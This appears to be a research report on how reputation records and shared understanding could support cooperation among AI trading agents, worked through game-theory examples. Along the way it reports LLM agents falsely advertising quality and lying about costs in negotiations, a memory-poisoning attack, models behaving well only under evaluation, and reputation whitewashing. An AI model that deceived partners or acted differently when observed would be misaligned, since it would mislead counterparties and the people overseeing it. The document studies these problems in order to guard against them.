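# Reputation and common ground as inputs to cooperation among AI agents

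## Cooperation problems, reputation and common ground

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over several steps and can act on other systems or communicate with them. Today it is usually a large language model with tools attached. People and companies have begun to let such agents deal with each other. Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* describes a future in which agents from different providers, working for users with different goals, buy services from one another, share resources, divide work and negotiate agreements. In this future, the designer of the platform where they meet may have little control over the agents' objectives.

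Two agents can fail to complete a deal that would benefit both, because one may cheat or both may act in good faith on different understandings of what they agreed. Information about reputation and common ground could help. A reputation is a record or summary of an agent's past conduct that future partners can consult. Common ground is what the parties to an interaction all accept and assume the others accept. This report considers giving both to an AI agent explicitly, as inputs to its decision.

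### A purchase between strangers

For example, a firm that sells kitchenware might want 400 product pages in Polish by Friday. It gives the job and a budget to a purchasing agent, which receives offers from three supplier agents it has never dealt with. One supplier agent promises "checked translations" for a third less than the other two charge.

The supplier may simply cheat. It knows how much work will go into the pages, and the buyer finds out only after paying, if at all. Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, built a simulated market around this gap. Each seller agent privately chooses the true quality of its goods and, separately, the quality it advertises. Leaving penalties aside, its profit on a sale is

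profit = P(advertised quality) − C(true quality),

where P is the price and C the cost of production. The price follows the claim and the cost follows the goods, so a seller who passes off low quality as high pockets the whole difference in cost. The buyer's gain is the value of what it really received minus the price of what the seller advertised, which means the buyer bears the loss. With OpenAI's GPT-4o playing both sides, sellers did misrepresent quality when buyers' ratings were the only check on them.

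Models newer than GPT-4o also make false claims. *Who Should Know What?* (2026) reproduces conversations from bargaining experiments with models such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5. In one conversation, between agents running on different models, the buyer's explanation of its offer includes a false claim about costs. The conversations were handpicked, so they don't show how often this happens, but they do show that false claims can come from the buyer as well as the supplier.

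The other difficulty can arise even when both agents are honest. Suppose the purchasing agent takes "checked" to mean that a second translator has read every page, while the supplier takes it to mean that software has looked for spelling mistakes. Both agree to "checked translations", and each does what it thinks it promised. Schoenegger, Carlson and colleagues (2026) give a similar case in *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication*. One agent instructs another to "flag high-risk cases". The first counts any concern as high-risk and the second counts only severe ones, so the second misses cases that the first wanted, while both believe they are enforcing the same policy. Schoenegger and colleagues argue that even two copies of one model can diverge like this, because fine-tuning, different system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives a model) and separate updates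 each shift how an agent uses a word.

A mismatch in understanding may not show in the conversation. *Illusion of Alignment* (2026) uses the term "apparent agreement" for moments when both participants in a dialogue use similar language and move on without objection, but may interpret what they agreed differently. A2A and MCP, two widely used protocols for agent communication, do not detect the mismatch either. According to *A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2025), they fix the format of a message but do not check that both agents understand the same thing by "book_flight" or even "New York".

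If the Polish pages arrive below the standard it paid for, the buyer may be unable to tell which of the two problems was the cause. The two problems need different remedies. A clearer definition of "checked" would have saved the order from the honest supplier but not the one from the dishonest supplier.

Less of this is hypothetical than it used to be. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) mentions one international competition that ran more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents. Agents have also traded real goods. For *Project Deal* (2026), Anthropic gave each of 69 employees a $100 budget and an agent built on its Claude model. Each agent interviewed its owner about what to buy and sell, then traded in an office marketplace. In the run that counted, the agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. They bargained in ordinary language without a preset protocol, and no human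 approved any of the deals.

So agents can trade without special mechanisms for trust or shared meaning, at least under those favorable conditions. The owners were volunteers from one company who met afterwards to hand over the goods, so anyone who had described a broken bicycle as sound would have had to face the buyer. All the agents also came from one developer. Even so, one agent excused a slow reply by claiming to have been busy moving into a new place. Anthropic suspects that the model was playing the part of a human online. Such a statement isn't fraud, but it would mislead a partner who relied on it just as much as a deliberate lie would.

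### When cheating is the better reply

Game theorists call the cheating problem a social dilemma: a situation in which each party gains by not cooperating, yet all are better off if all cooperate. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. Put into the terms of the purchase, the supplier cooperates by doing the full job and defects by skimping. The buyer cooperates by paying in full and defects by disputing the invoice on a pretext. Each chooses without knowing the other's choice. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, a set of tests of cooperation between language models, use these payoffs, with the buyer's number first here:

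| | Supplier cooperates | Supplier defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyer cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Buyer defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the supplier does the full job, the buyer gets 2 by paying and 3 by disputing the invoice. If the supplier skimps, the buyer gets 0 by paying and 1 by disputing. Defection gives the buyer one more point whatever the supplier does, so it strictly dominates cooperation. The table is symmetrical, so the same is true for the supplier. Both therefore defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 2 each by cooperating.

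Put another way, a player who cooperates gives up 1 point and gives the other player 2. If both cooperate, each comes out 1 point ahead, but each would rather receive the 2 points without giving up any.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) points out that, for the argument to hold, each player needs to know only its own payoffs. Neither has to be malicious or think ill of the other. The entry also gives an example close to ordinary trade. Bill owns a blue cap and Rose owns a red one, but each likes the other's colour better. Each must decide whether to keep their cap or give it to the other. Suppose each values their own cap at 1 and the other's at 2. If both keep, each has 1, and if both give, each has 2. If only one gives, the giver has 0 and the other has 3. These are the payoffs in the table. Any exchange in which each side could hold back its half has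 the same structure, and the entry concludes that a market has to overcome the dilemma or avoid it.

Everything so far assumes a one-shot game, in which the players can't see any history and their choices don't affect later encounters. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues found that recent language models mostly defect in such games.

### When both would gladly cooperate

In a coordination problem, the parties want matching choices and must work out which ones. The stag hunt is the classic example to compare with the prisoner's dilemma. *The Stag Hunt* (Skyrms, 2001) traces it to a passage in Rousseau. Two hunters can bring down a stag if both stay at their posts, and a share of the stag is worth more than a hare. Either can leave and catch a hare alone, but the other then goes hungry.

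In the stag hunt, a hunter who is sure the partner will stay does best by staying too, so the only reason to go after the hare is doubt about the partner. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy assigns payoffs of 4 for a share of the stag, 3 for a hare and 0 for waiting alone. A hunter who wants the highest average payoff should then stay only if the chance that the partner stays exceeds three in four. At even odds, going after the hare is the better choice, although both hunters would rather have the stag.

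Agents face the same problem when they divide work. Suppose the translation supplier needs a second agent to lay out the Polish pages, and each must reserve capacity before it hears from the other. If both reserve, both profit, but an agent that reserves alone wastes its time. Language models do not always manage this easier-looking game, called a stag hunt. In tests by Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 regularly struggled to find and play the better of the game's two stable outcomes.

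In the stag hunt, an agent that reliably learns its partner will keep hunting the stag does best by staying too. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting is the better choice whether or not the partner cooperates, so learning that the partner will cooperate gives an agent no reason to do the same. A record of good conduct therefore cannot produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma merely by reassuring the agent that reads it.

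The supplier's record can help in two other ways. First, it can help the purchasing agent decide whether to deal with the supplier at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an "optional" version of the game in which either player can stay out, and both then receive a payoff better than mutual defection but worse than mutual cooperation. Staying out is the best reply to a defector in this version, so an agent that can recognise a likely cheat can avoid the loss by going to the next supplier on the list. Second, the record gives the supplier something to lose if it expects more business and later buyers will check the record. Skimping on this order could then reduce its future business, a loss that the table above leaves out.

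### What reputation and common ground each supply

Reputation is familiar from online marketplaces, where new buyers check a seller's ratings or past transactions. It mainly indicates whether a partner will keep its word. But it is only as reliable as the judgments behind it, and Project Deal gives some reason for caution. In the runs where Anthropic assigned some participants a weaker model, those participants got worse prices but rated their deals as no less fair than the others did (4.06 against 4.05 on a scale of 1 to 7, where 4 is the balanced middle). A reputation record built from such ratings would not have shown the disadvantage, because the raters had not noticed it.

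Common ground mainly affects whether both parties understand their agreement the same way. It requires more than both having the same information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024) gives an example in which Betty emails Fred that she will be in town tomorrow, then sends Barney the same message separately. Both men know that she is coming, but neither knows that the other knows. If she had written to them jointly, her visit would have been common ground between them, and either could have said "let's have dinner with her" without explaining. Similarly, the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that if two people in London are to meet at the British Museum at noon, it is not enough for each to privately expect to do so.

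Promises enter common ground too. When Barney tells Betty "I'll feed the cat", it becomes common ground between them that he has made a commitment, and she can hold him to it later. Common ground can also include things that aren't true. Two agents can work well together by assuming, for pricing, that a page has 300 words, even when both know that some pages are longer. But they can't work well together if their assumptions differ. People guard against such mismatches through what linguists call grounding, in which speakers establish that something has been understood and accepted. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026) finds that language-model agents often do this badly.

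Reputation depends on common ground, because a rating means little unless both parties understood their agreement the same way. In the market that Lei and colleagues simulated, a buyer is meant to give a thumbs-up if the goods meet or exceed the advertised quality and a thumbs-down if they fall short. This works because quality there is either high or low and everyone reads the label the same way. The kitchenware firm has no such label. If its agent marks the supplier down for unchecked translations, but the supplier ran the spelling check it thought it had promised, the rating records a misunderstanding as bad faith and misleads every later buyer. Common ground alone does not protect buyers from a supplier that understands the terms and breaks them anyway.

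### Giving an agent these things directly

A first-class input is information that an agent receives explicitly and separately when making a decision, so the agent does not have to infer it. Two versions of the purchasing agent show the difference.

The first agent has only the current conversation, in which the supplier says that it has "years of experience" and that the pages will be "checked". It must judge the supplier's honesty from text the supplier wrote. It must also reconstruct the terms from perhaps forty messages in which the two haggled over price and deadline and changed their minds once or twice.

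In the second version, the agent gets the same conversation and two more items. The first is a structured record from a source other than the supplier, showing that this identity has completed 212 orders and that buyers disputed nine of them, six over quality. The second is a list of agreements that both agents hold and have confirmed: "checked" means that a second translator has read the page, "Friday" means noon in Warsaw, and the price covers one round of corrections. The agent can compare suppliers by their records before it negotiates, and compare the delivery with the list before it pays or leaves a rating.

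Buyer agents in the simulation by Lei and colleagues saw each seller's thumbs-up and thumbs-down counts alongside the price and advertised quality, which is the simplest form of reputation input. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) includes a table of current protocols and the questions they address. MCP covers whether an agent can reach a resource, and x402, a payment protocol, covers whether it can pay. ERC-8004, a proposed standard for the Ethereum blockchain, covers whether an agent is who it claims to be and whether it has behaved well. The table also lists a question that no protocol yet addresses, which is who gets a resource that many agents want. It does not include the question of whether two agents mean the same thing. These examples suggest that there is some public infrastructure for reputation but hardly any for common ground.

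An explicit input can still be unreliable, ambiguous or ignored. The 212 orders may be fake, or may belong to an agent that has since switched to a different model. The two agents may confirm the same sentence about second translators but disagree about who counts as a translator. The purchasing agent may see the record and take the cheapest offer anyway. Supplying reputation and common ground together as first-class inputs is a design idea pieced together from separate lines of work, and no established research programme supports it. Whether it is worth building depends on how these signals perform in game theory, in experiments with language-model agents and in the few systems already running. The first question is what changes when two agents expect to meet again.

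## How repeated interaction differs from a single encounter

In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, a supplier that skimps on the Polish pages earns 3 points instead of 2, with no later consequences. If the kitchenware firm may order again next month and both agents remember how the last order went, skimping still earns the extra point today, but the supplier may lose more than a point later. Whether it does depends mostly on how likely the next order is.

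### The same partner again

Game theorists write δ (delta) for the continuation probability, the chance that another round follows the present one. It works like a biased coin flip after every order. The expected number of rounds is

1 + δ + δ² + δ³ + … = 1/(1 − δ),

so δ = 0.8 means five rounds on average. A particular relationship may last for one order or for twenty. The coin has no memory, so an agent that has reached its tenth order can still expect five, counting that one. The end never comes into view.

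Suppose both agents use a strategy game theorists call grim trigger, which is to cooperate until someone defects and then defect in every later round. If the buyer plays it, the supplier can either cooperate throughout or defect now. If it defects now, it gets 1 in each later round, because the buyer will keep defecting and the supplier's best reply is to defect too.

Cooperate throughout: 2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2/(1 − δ)

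Defect now: 3 + δ + δ² + … = 3 + δ/(1 − δ)

The supplier does at least as well by cooperating as by cheating when 2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3 + δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 2 ≥ 3 − 2δ, or δ ≥ 1/2. At δ = 0.8, the supplier expects 10 points from cooperating and 7 from cheating. At δ = 0.3, it expects about 2.9 from cooperating and 3.4 from cheating, so it cheats.

The threshold of one half is what a player gives up by cooperating (1) divided by what the other player gains (2). If the other player gained 10 instead, a one-in-ten chance of another round would be enough.

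This is direct reciprocity, which means cooperating with a partner according to how that partner treated you. Tit-for-tat is a milder version that starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's previous move. With these payoffs, the δ needed to deter cheating is one half under tit-for-tat too. After a mistake, however, one botched order ends cooperation permanently under grim trigger, while a supplier facing tit-for-tat can win the buyer back by cooperating through one round of retaliation.

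People respond to δ roughly as the theory predicts. In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó had some volunteers play prisoner's dilemmas with a random continuation rule and others play games of fixed length. The prospect of further rounds significantly reduced opportunistic play, and its effect closely followed the theoretical predictions.

### A known last round

If a contract for exactly five orders replaces the coin, no later orders follow the fifth, so the agents are back in the one-shot game and both defect. Both can foresee this, so nothing they do in the fourth order affects the fifth, and they defect in the fourth as well. By the same reasoning, they defect in the third, second and first orders, and they would also defect throughout a contract for 500 orders.

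Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, found this result disturbing because people in experiments often cooperate for a good while in games of known length. They found that a small doubt about the other player was enough to explain this cooperation between self-interested players.

Suppose the buyer thinks there is a 10% chance that the supplier can only play tit-for-tat, but the supplier is actually self-interested. If the supplier ever defects after the buyer has cooperated, the buyer will know it is self-interested, because a tit-for-tat player would never do that. Both then reason backward from the last order and defect for the rest of the contract. The supplier can therefore exploit its reputation only once, so while many orders remain, it does better to imitate tit-for-tat.

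The buyer can cooperate until the supplier first defects. Compared with mutual defection, this gains the buyer 1 point a round if the supplier plays tit-for-tat and loses at most 1 point in total if it doesn't. If the probability that the supplier plays tit-for-tat is 0.1 and 100 rounds remain, the expected gain is at least 0.1 × 100 − 1 = 9 points.

Kreps and colleagues use bounds like this one to prove that the number of rounds in which anybody defects has a ceiling, which depends on the size of the doubt and the payoffs but not on the length of the game. With the purchase payoffs and the 10% doubt, their formula implies that nobody defects while more than 83 rounds remain (leaving aside equilibria that the players could jointly improve on). In a game of 1,000 rounds, the players therefore cooperate for at least the first 900. In a contract of five orders, the formula doesn't guarantee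 any cooperation. Kreps and colleagues note that the bound is loose, so players may cooperate more in short games than it suggests, but the proof doesn't show that they will.

The kind of doubt also matters. If the buyer suspects only that the supplier prefers mutual cooperation to cheating, and the supplier knows the buyer's payoffs, both still defect in every round. If each side suspects that the other has this preference, cooperation can last until near the end, but only if each expects the other to cooperate.

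The same paper also shows that two players can cooperate because a fact they both know is not common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Suppose the supplier is not a tit-for-tat player and the buyer knows it, but the supplier isn't sure that the buyer knows. The supplier keeps acting like a tit-for-tat player in case the buyer believes it, and the buyer pretends to believe it because pretending is to the buyer's advantage. They cooperate until near the end, even though neither is fooled. According to *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma When the Number of Stages Is Not Commonly Known*, a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds is also enough to make cooperation possible.

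More common ground doesn't always improve cooperation. If two agents confirm to each other that an order is their last, they remove the uncertainty about future trades that might have kept them honest. A platform might do better to leave the end of a trading relationship open than to specify it in the terms.

Some evidence suggests that people behave this way. In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Andreoni and Miller tested the Kreps model in the laboratory and judged it a good predictor of how people played.

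### When the partner changes every round

A purchasing agent may place hundreds of orders and still deal with most suppliers only once. Buyers and suppliers both keep trading in the market, but rarely with each other. Direct reciprocity fails in these one-time deals because a cheated buyer has no later order with that supplier in which to retaliate. The supplier's next customer also doesn't know about the cheating.

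*Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) showed that a community can sometimes sustain cooperation even if its members know only what has happened to them personally. *Lecture 16* (Pei, 2023) explains how. An even number of players pair off at random each round and play the prisoner's dilemma. They can't recognise their partners or see any other match. Everyone starts by cooperating, and anyone who has seen a defection defects from then on, whoever the partner is.

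A single act of cheating then spreads from player to player. The cheat and its victim both defect in the next round, their partners then start defecting too, and the number of defectors can double each round until the cheat is matched with one of them. If the players care enough about the future (a δ close enough to 1), the eventual loss outweighs the immediate gain, so nobody cheats.

The weak point is the victim's motive for punishing. If a buyer's first partner in a market of 100 agents cheats it, the buyer can still expect almost everyone else to keep cooperating. Defecting would gain it a point in the next round but help destroy a market it still has to trade in. It may prefer to keep cooperating, and if victims do that, the threat of punishment won't deter cheating. Kandori's proof avoids this problem by assuming that an agent loses a lot by cooperating with a defector. In the purchase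 example that loss is only 1 point (0 instead of 1), and the loss the proof requires grows with the community. Pei calls it implausibly large for big populations. The scheme is also fragile, since one mistaken defection eventually ends cooperation across the whole market. Fudenberg and Wolitzky point out in *Noise-Tolerant Community Enforcement* that the classic models of this kind leave out noise.

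Ellison partly solved this problem in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching* (1994). All players see the same random number after each round, and some numbers trigger an amnesty that returns everyone to cooperation. Because punishment no longer lasts forever, a victim does less damage by punishing and is more willing to do it. Ellison showed that sufficiently patient players can sustain cooperation this way whatever the exact payoffs, even with small amounts of noise. He also showed that they can do so without the random number. Agents that always defect are harder to deal with than occasional slips. Pei explains that a player that believes many others always defect may see no reason to cooperate after an amnesty.

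Even this may not carry over to the translation order, because a buyer that stops trusting suppliers does not gain from it the way a defector in the prisoner's dilemma does. Pei describes a game closer to ordinary trade, in which a seller chooses high or low effort and a buyer chooses whether to trust. The buyer gets 1 from trusting a diligent seller, −1 from trusting a lazy one and 0 from staying away. A buyer that has met one lazy seller still expects the next one to be diligent, so it would lose a point by refusing to trust, and distrust never starts to spread. Later work solved this problem for large communities of very patient players, but everyone has to follow a three-phase schedule. In the second phase, all the sellers put in low effort and the buyers trust them anyway. It seems unlikely that anyone would run a marketplace this way.

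Kandori's other result is more useful here. A community can reach any mutually beneficial outcome if each agent carries a label, such as a reputation, a membership or a licence, and the community updates the labels systematically. The labels let partners punish only the agents that cheat.

### How many partners must know the record

In indirect reciprocity, an agent decides whether to cooperate with a partner based on how that partner treated others. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* explains that this requires only that group members keep assessing one another and act on those assessments, so no two agents need to meet twice.

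Nowak and Sigmund modelled how indirect reciprocity could evolve and quantified how much agents need to know about each other's reputations. In their model, as *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* describes it, a donor decides whether to bear a cost c to give a recipient a larger benefit b. *Dissociative Identity* (Hu, Rong and Van Kleek, 2026) states that indirect reciprocity can sustain cooperation only if q > c/b, where q is the probability that an agent knows its partner's reputation.

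The purchase payoffs show where this comes from. Suppose every agent in the market cooperates unless it knows that its partner is a cheat. Honest agents then get 2 from each other. A cheat gets 3 from a partner that doesn't know its record and 1 from a partner that does, so its average is

3(1 − q) + 1q = 3 − 2q.

Honest agents average 2, while a cheat averages 3 − 2q, where q is the share of partners who know its record. Honest agents therefore do better when q > 1/2. If only 40% of partners know the record, the cheat averages 2.2 and does better than the honest agents around it. If 70% know it, the cheat averages 1.6. The threshold of 1/2 is c/b, with a cost c of 1 and a benefit b of 2, and *Scaling the phase-planes of social dilemma strengths shows game-class changes* gives the same expression for payoffs in general.

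The ratio is the same as in the repeated game with one partner, and for a similar reason. There, δ was the chance that the victim would get to respond. Here, q is the chance that a later partner can respond in the victim's place. The formula for q takes it for granted that the cheat already has a record and will go on trading. An agent still deciding whether to cheat for the first time must also allow for the chance that it never trades again. It would get 3 now and an average of 3 − 2q in each later round, and comparing this with steady cooperation gives a combined condition:

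q × δ ≥ 1/2.

With δ = 0.8, at least 62.5% of partners must know the record. A reputation system therefore starts at a disadvantage compared with a lasting relationship, in which the partner always knows what happened.

The calculation rests on several assumptions that a real market could break:

- Agents that don't know a partner's record give it the benefit of the doubt. If they refuse all strangers, an honest newcomer can't get started.
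- The record is accurate and describes the agent that is about to act. Nakamura and Masuda (2011), in *Indirect Reciprocity under Incomplete Observation*, note that earlier models had allowed for players who lack information about each other but not for observers who lack it when they hand out the reputations.
- A cheat can't choose its victims. If it can seek out buyers that never check records, q for its trades will be lower than q for the market.
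- An agent that refuses to cooperate with a known cheat keeps its own good name. The simplest scoring rule breaks this assumption, because it marks down anyone who withholds help, whatever the reason. Later models found that cooperation under that rule is not stable once agents make mistakes.

Hu and colleagues add that agents must keep interacting and that both the agent and the community must remember what happened. They doubt that agents built on language models meet these conditions.

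### Possible, but not guaranteed

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde and colleagues prove a theorem that covers both repetition and reputation. It uses two standard kinds of equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. In a subgame perfect equilibrium, this also holds from every point the game could reach, including points it never reaches if all players follow their strategies. This stricter condition rules out equilibria that rely on threats a player would not want to carry out.

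The theorem applies to any outcome of the one-shot game that every player prefers to one of the game's Nash equilibria. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation is such an outcome, and mutual defection is the equilibrium. If δ is high enough, players who repeat the game with the same partner can get that outcome's payoffs in a subgame perfect equilibrium. They can also do so with changing partners if each can see the partner's full history, the histories of that partner's earlier partners, and so on.

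The proof for repetition is the grim trigger argument. In the proof for reputation, every agent starts "good" and turns "bad" if it fails to cooperate when everyone in the match is good. Agents cooperate in a match only if all of them are good. To apply this rule, an agent has to distinguish a partner that cheated from one that was punishing a cheater. That depends on the standing of the partner's earlier partner, which depends on the match before that one, so the theorem requires a long trail of records.

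Tewolde and colleagues guarantee cooperation only as a Nash equilibrium when agents see a simpler record of the partner's own interactions, or any record that covers a limited number of rounds. In their experiments, agents saw only the last three rounds, and δ was 0.8. Three rounds of punishment are enough to make cheating a net loss, because a cheat gains 1 point and then expects to lose 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512, or about 1.95. But the proof no longer shows that the other agents would want to carry out the punishment.

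Even the full theorem shows only what can happen. As Tewolde and colleagues note, universal defection remains an equilibrium under both mechanisms. If every other agent defects regardless of an agent's record, a good record brings no benefit and the best reply is to defect too. The calculation with q leads to the same result. A lone agent that cooperates with strangers in a market full of cheats gets 0 from each partner whose record it doesn't know and 1 from each partner it recognises as a cheat, while the cheats get 1 every time.

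The choice is easier to see in a table. Let each agent choose once between grim trigger and permanent defection, with δ = 0.8. These are the expected totals over the whole relationship, with the buyer's number first:

| | Supplier plays grim trigger | Supplier always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyer plays grim trigger** | 10, 10 | 4, 7 |
| **Buyer always defects** | 7, 4 | 5, 5 |

Repetition has turned the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. An agent that expects its partner to play grim trigger does best by playing it too (a payoff of 10 rather than 7), and one that expects permanent defection does best by defecting (5 rather than 4). A buyer should cooperate if it thinks there is at least a one-in-four chance that the supplier will, which is a lower threshold than in the hunters' version.

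A record of past behavior makes cooperation a possible equilibrium but doesn't ensure that agents reach it. They also need a reason to expect others to read the record and act on it in the same way, which the record alone doesn't provide. Experiments are needed to find out which equilibrium language models settle into. In tests by Tewolde and colleagues, the models cooperated much less under reputation than under repetition.

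### What a one-shot test cannot measure

Recent models mostly defect in one-shot games, but this is weak evidence of how they would behave in a market where they deal with each other repeatedly, because an agent that would never cooperate and one that would cooperate for years if it benefited would both defect in a single game.

Retaliation can't appear in a single round because there is no earlier defection to answer. It may not appear in a long game either, since an agent that always cooperates and one that plays grim trigger behave identically until somebody defects. The tester therefore needs a partner that defects in a chosen round. To measure forgiveness, that partner must then cooperate for a while so the tester can see whether the agent resumes cooperating and how long it takes.

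An agent can plan a betrayal for the last round only if it can foresee which round will be last. A random ending suits most other purposes but hides this behaviour. Tewolde and colleagues stopped their repeated games after 15 rounds but told the models that another round might always follow, so the models had no known last round to exploit. An agent that never cheated under those conditions might still cheat on the final order of a fixed contract.

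It is hard to tell when an agent is cooperating to build a reputation, because any single act of cooperation could have another motive. One way to test for this is to run the same agent twice, once where later partners can see its record and once where they can't, and check whether it gives up more in the early rounds when its record is visible. A self-interested agent will make that sacrifice only if its reputation lasts long enough for the later benefits to outweigh it.

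## What a reputation is attached to when the agent is software

The calculations so far assume that the agent a record describes is the agent about to act. That assumption is usually safe for a human translator, but it may not be for a software supplier. Suppose the supplier in the Polish order did its first 200 jobs with one language model, and buyers disputed two of them. Its operator then switched to a cheaper model, and buyers disputed seven of the next 12. The public record shows nine disputes in 212 jobs, or about 4%, but the dispute rate with the model the kitchenware firm would be getting is 58%.

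### What can change behind one name

Hu and colleagues list six parts of an agent that can each change while its name stays the same: the model's weights (the numbers set during training), the code that organises its steps, its external memory, its prompts, the tools it may use and the context of the current run.

Companies that provide models update them, so an agent's weights may change without its operator doing anything, while the agent keeps its ratings. A new system prompt can matter as much as a new model. Hu and colleagues cite a study by Deshpande and colleagues in which assigning a persona made an unchanged model's output up to six times as toxic. An agent that used to only translate can do new kinds of harm once it has new tools, such as access to a bank account. Outsiders can also tamper with an agent's memory. An attack called MINJA planted false memories with 98.2% success using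 only queries. The owner may also sell the business, including its ratings, to someone with lower standards.

According to *AI Identity* (2026), a model stays the same until someone retrains it, but a configured agent, with its particular prompt and tools, may last only for a session or a task. Developers often publish a model card that describes a model and its training, but the card gives no cryptographic guarantee that the model running is the one it describes.

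### One past, many copies

Copying also makes it hard to count agents. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine a user who asks an assistant to speed up the home internet connection. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself, which consult agents built on other companies' models. Three months later, federal investigators explain that the house has been using a defence contractor's network. The eighteen assistants might count as one agent, because they started out identical, or as eighteen, because each had its own task and memory.

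Neither answer works well for a reputation system. If all eighteen share one record, a copy that cheats on every order adds less than six percentage points to the shared dispute rate, provided the copies do equal work. If each copy has its own record, the new ones start with no history, although buyers already know a lot about how identical software behaves. Each copy could instead inherit the record up to the moment of copying, but then an operator can turn one record of 212 orders into eighteen at almost no cost and cheat eighteen buyers at once, before any of them can warn the others.

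### The argument for giving up on reputation

Hu and colleagues describe reputation as a feedback loop. An agent acts, and others judge what it did. Their judgments reward or punish the agent and also go into a record under its name. A good record makes the agent credible, so people delegate more work to it, and that work produces more conduct to judge. For the loop to function, they argue, eight conditions must hold, and language-model agents fail them:

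| Condition | What it requires | Why agents fail it, according to Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent identity | The entity that earned the ratings acts next | Operators can swap parts under the same name |
| Behavioural continuity | Past conduct predicts future conduct | Prompts switch the persona, and it drifts even without them |
| Iteration | The same entities keep meeting | A different system may turn up under the old name |
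| Memory | Agent and community both retain what happened | Use does not change the weights, and operators can wipe external memory |
| Observability | Others see the conduct or get reliable reports | A model can behave well under evaluation and differently elsewhere |
| Sanction sensitivity | A bad name costs the agent something and changes what it does | Software feels no loss, and a lesson held in its context vanishes at a reset |
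| Costly identity | A new name is expensive | A fresh instance takes seconds to start |
| Social learning | Others see the punishment and adjust | Each agent works in its own context |

Hu and colleagues trace all eight conditions to the human body, which persists, suffers and is hard to duplicate. Agents have no fixed boundary, no stable character, no memory that others can't detach, and nothing to make one copy unique. Buyers therefore can't tell which system they are rating or predict what it will do, and punishment can't reform it. Hu and colleagues call the result a credibility trap, in which a high score leads people to delegate more even though it no longer reflects the agent's conduct. An operator can exploit this by changing the configuration under a trusted name, by whitewashing (dropping a bad name for a new one), or by cloning a trusted agent and altering the clone.

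The title of Hu and colleagues' paper refers to dissociative identity disorder, in which one person has two or more distinct personality states with gaps in recall. Courts have never settled on how to assign responsibility in these cases. Some have held each state responsible for its own acts, some have treated the states as symptoms, and others have held the body responsible. Hu and colleagues think agents are a harder case because they don't even share a body.

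One proposal is to replace reputation with rules enforced in advance. A cryptographic link would tie an agent's identity to its configuration, monitors would compare its actions with its declared behaviour while it works, and the platform would restrict or shut down the agent if it deviated.

The paper answers several objections. Companies have reputations without having bodies, but it argues that this is only because shareholders lose money and executives can go to prison. Holding operators accountable works for today's services, but will work less well as chains of delegation lengthen and some agents end up with no owner. Better training may make an agent's character more stable, but it doesn't prevent the swapping and copying. Models that keep learning after release would have something closer to memory, but their behaviour would also keep changing.

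### Predicting conduct and deterring misconduct

A record has two uses, and the eight conditions don't all apply to both. One use is to predict conduct, as a driver uses a crash-test rating, and this works whether or not the agent cares about its record. Prediction requires something that persists, behaves consistently and can be observed by others. Fixed weights prevent an agent from learning from experience, but they also make its record more informative. If nobody changes the model, prompt or tools, next month's translations should resemble this month's, perhaps more closely than those of a person who has spent the month learning.

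An agent's record stops predicting its behavior if the agent is changed without notice or behaves well only while building that record. Hu and colleagues conclude that a score for a language-model agent is systematically misleading rather than just noisy. This seems right for a system built to deceive but too strong for one whose operator leaves it unchanged. Their argument doesn't establish how many agents in a real market are of each kind.

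A reputation can deter cheating only if some party expects to trade again under the same record, would be worse off taking a new name, and loses something it values when the record gets worse. That party must compare what it would earn by being honest with what it would earn by cheating, and the comparison must affect its choice. Experiments are needed to test whether it does. The party doesn't need to feel pain or remember an earlier punishment, and an agent could get the facts for the comparison from each prompt.

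Hu and colleagues also discuss RepuNet, a successful reputation system for language-model agents. They attribute its success to the agents' persistent identities and stable configurations, and to the absence of adversaries. They take this to confirm that reputation works where those conditions hold, so the disagreement is about whether a market can create them. Their own first remedy would help create them, since a change to an agent's configuration would trigger a new evaluation and reset its reputation, which assumes that the agent has a reputation to reset.

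Rules enforced in advance also solve only part of the buyer's problem. A monitor can stop the supplier from exceeding the budget or opening files it shouldn't, but it is much less likely to detect badly written Polish. A buyer choosing among three compliant suppliers would still want to know how earlier customers fared. The argument is a good reason not to trust a score attached only to a name, but it doesn't show that buyers should do without records.

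### Attaching the record to something that lasts

A rating meant for prediction would naturally attach to a fixed configuration. The operator would prove which model, prompt and tools are running, and the record would cover only jobs done with that combination. In the example above, the firm would see twelve orders and seven disputes. Hu and colleagues regard zero-knowledge proofs, which can confirm a configuration without revealing its contents, as the most serious effort in this direction. It is hard to decide how large a change should clear the record. If correcting a typo in the prompt clears it, honest operators will never accumulate one, but if small edits don't clear it, an operator can look for a small edit that significantly changes the agent's behavior and still keep the old record.

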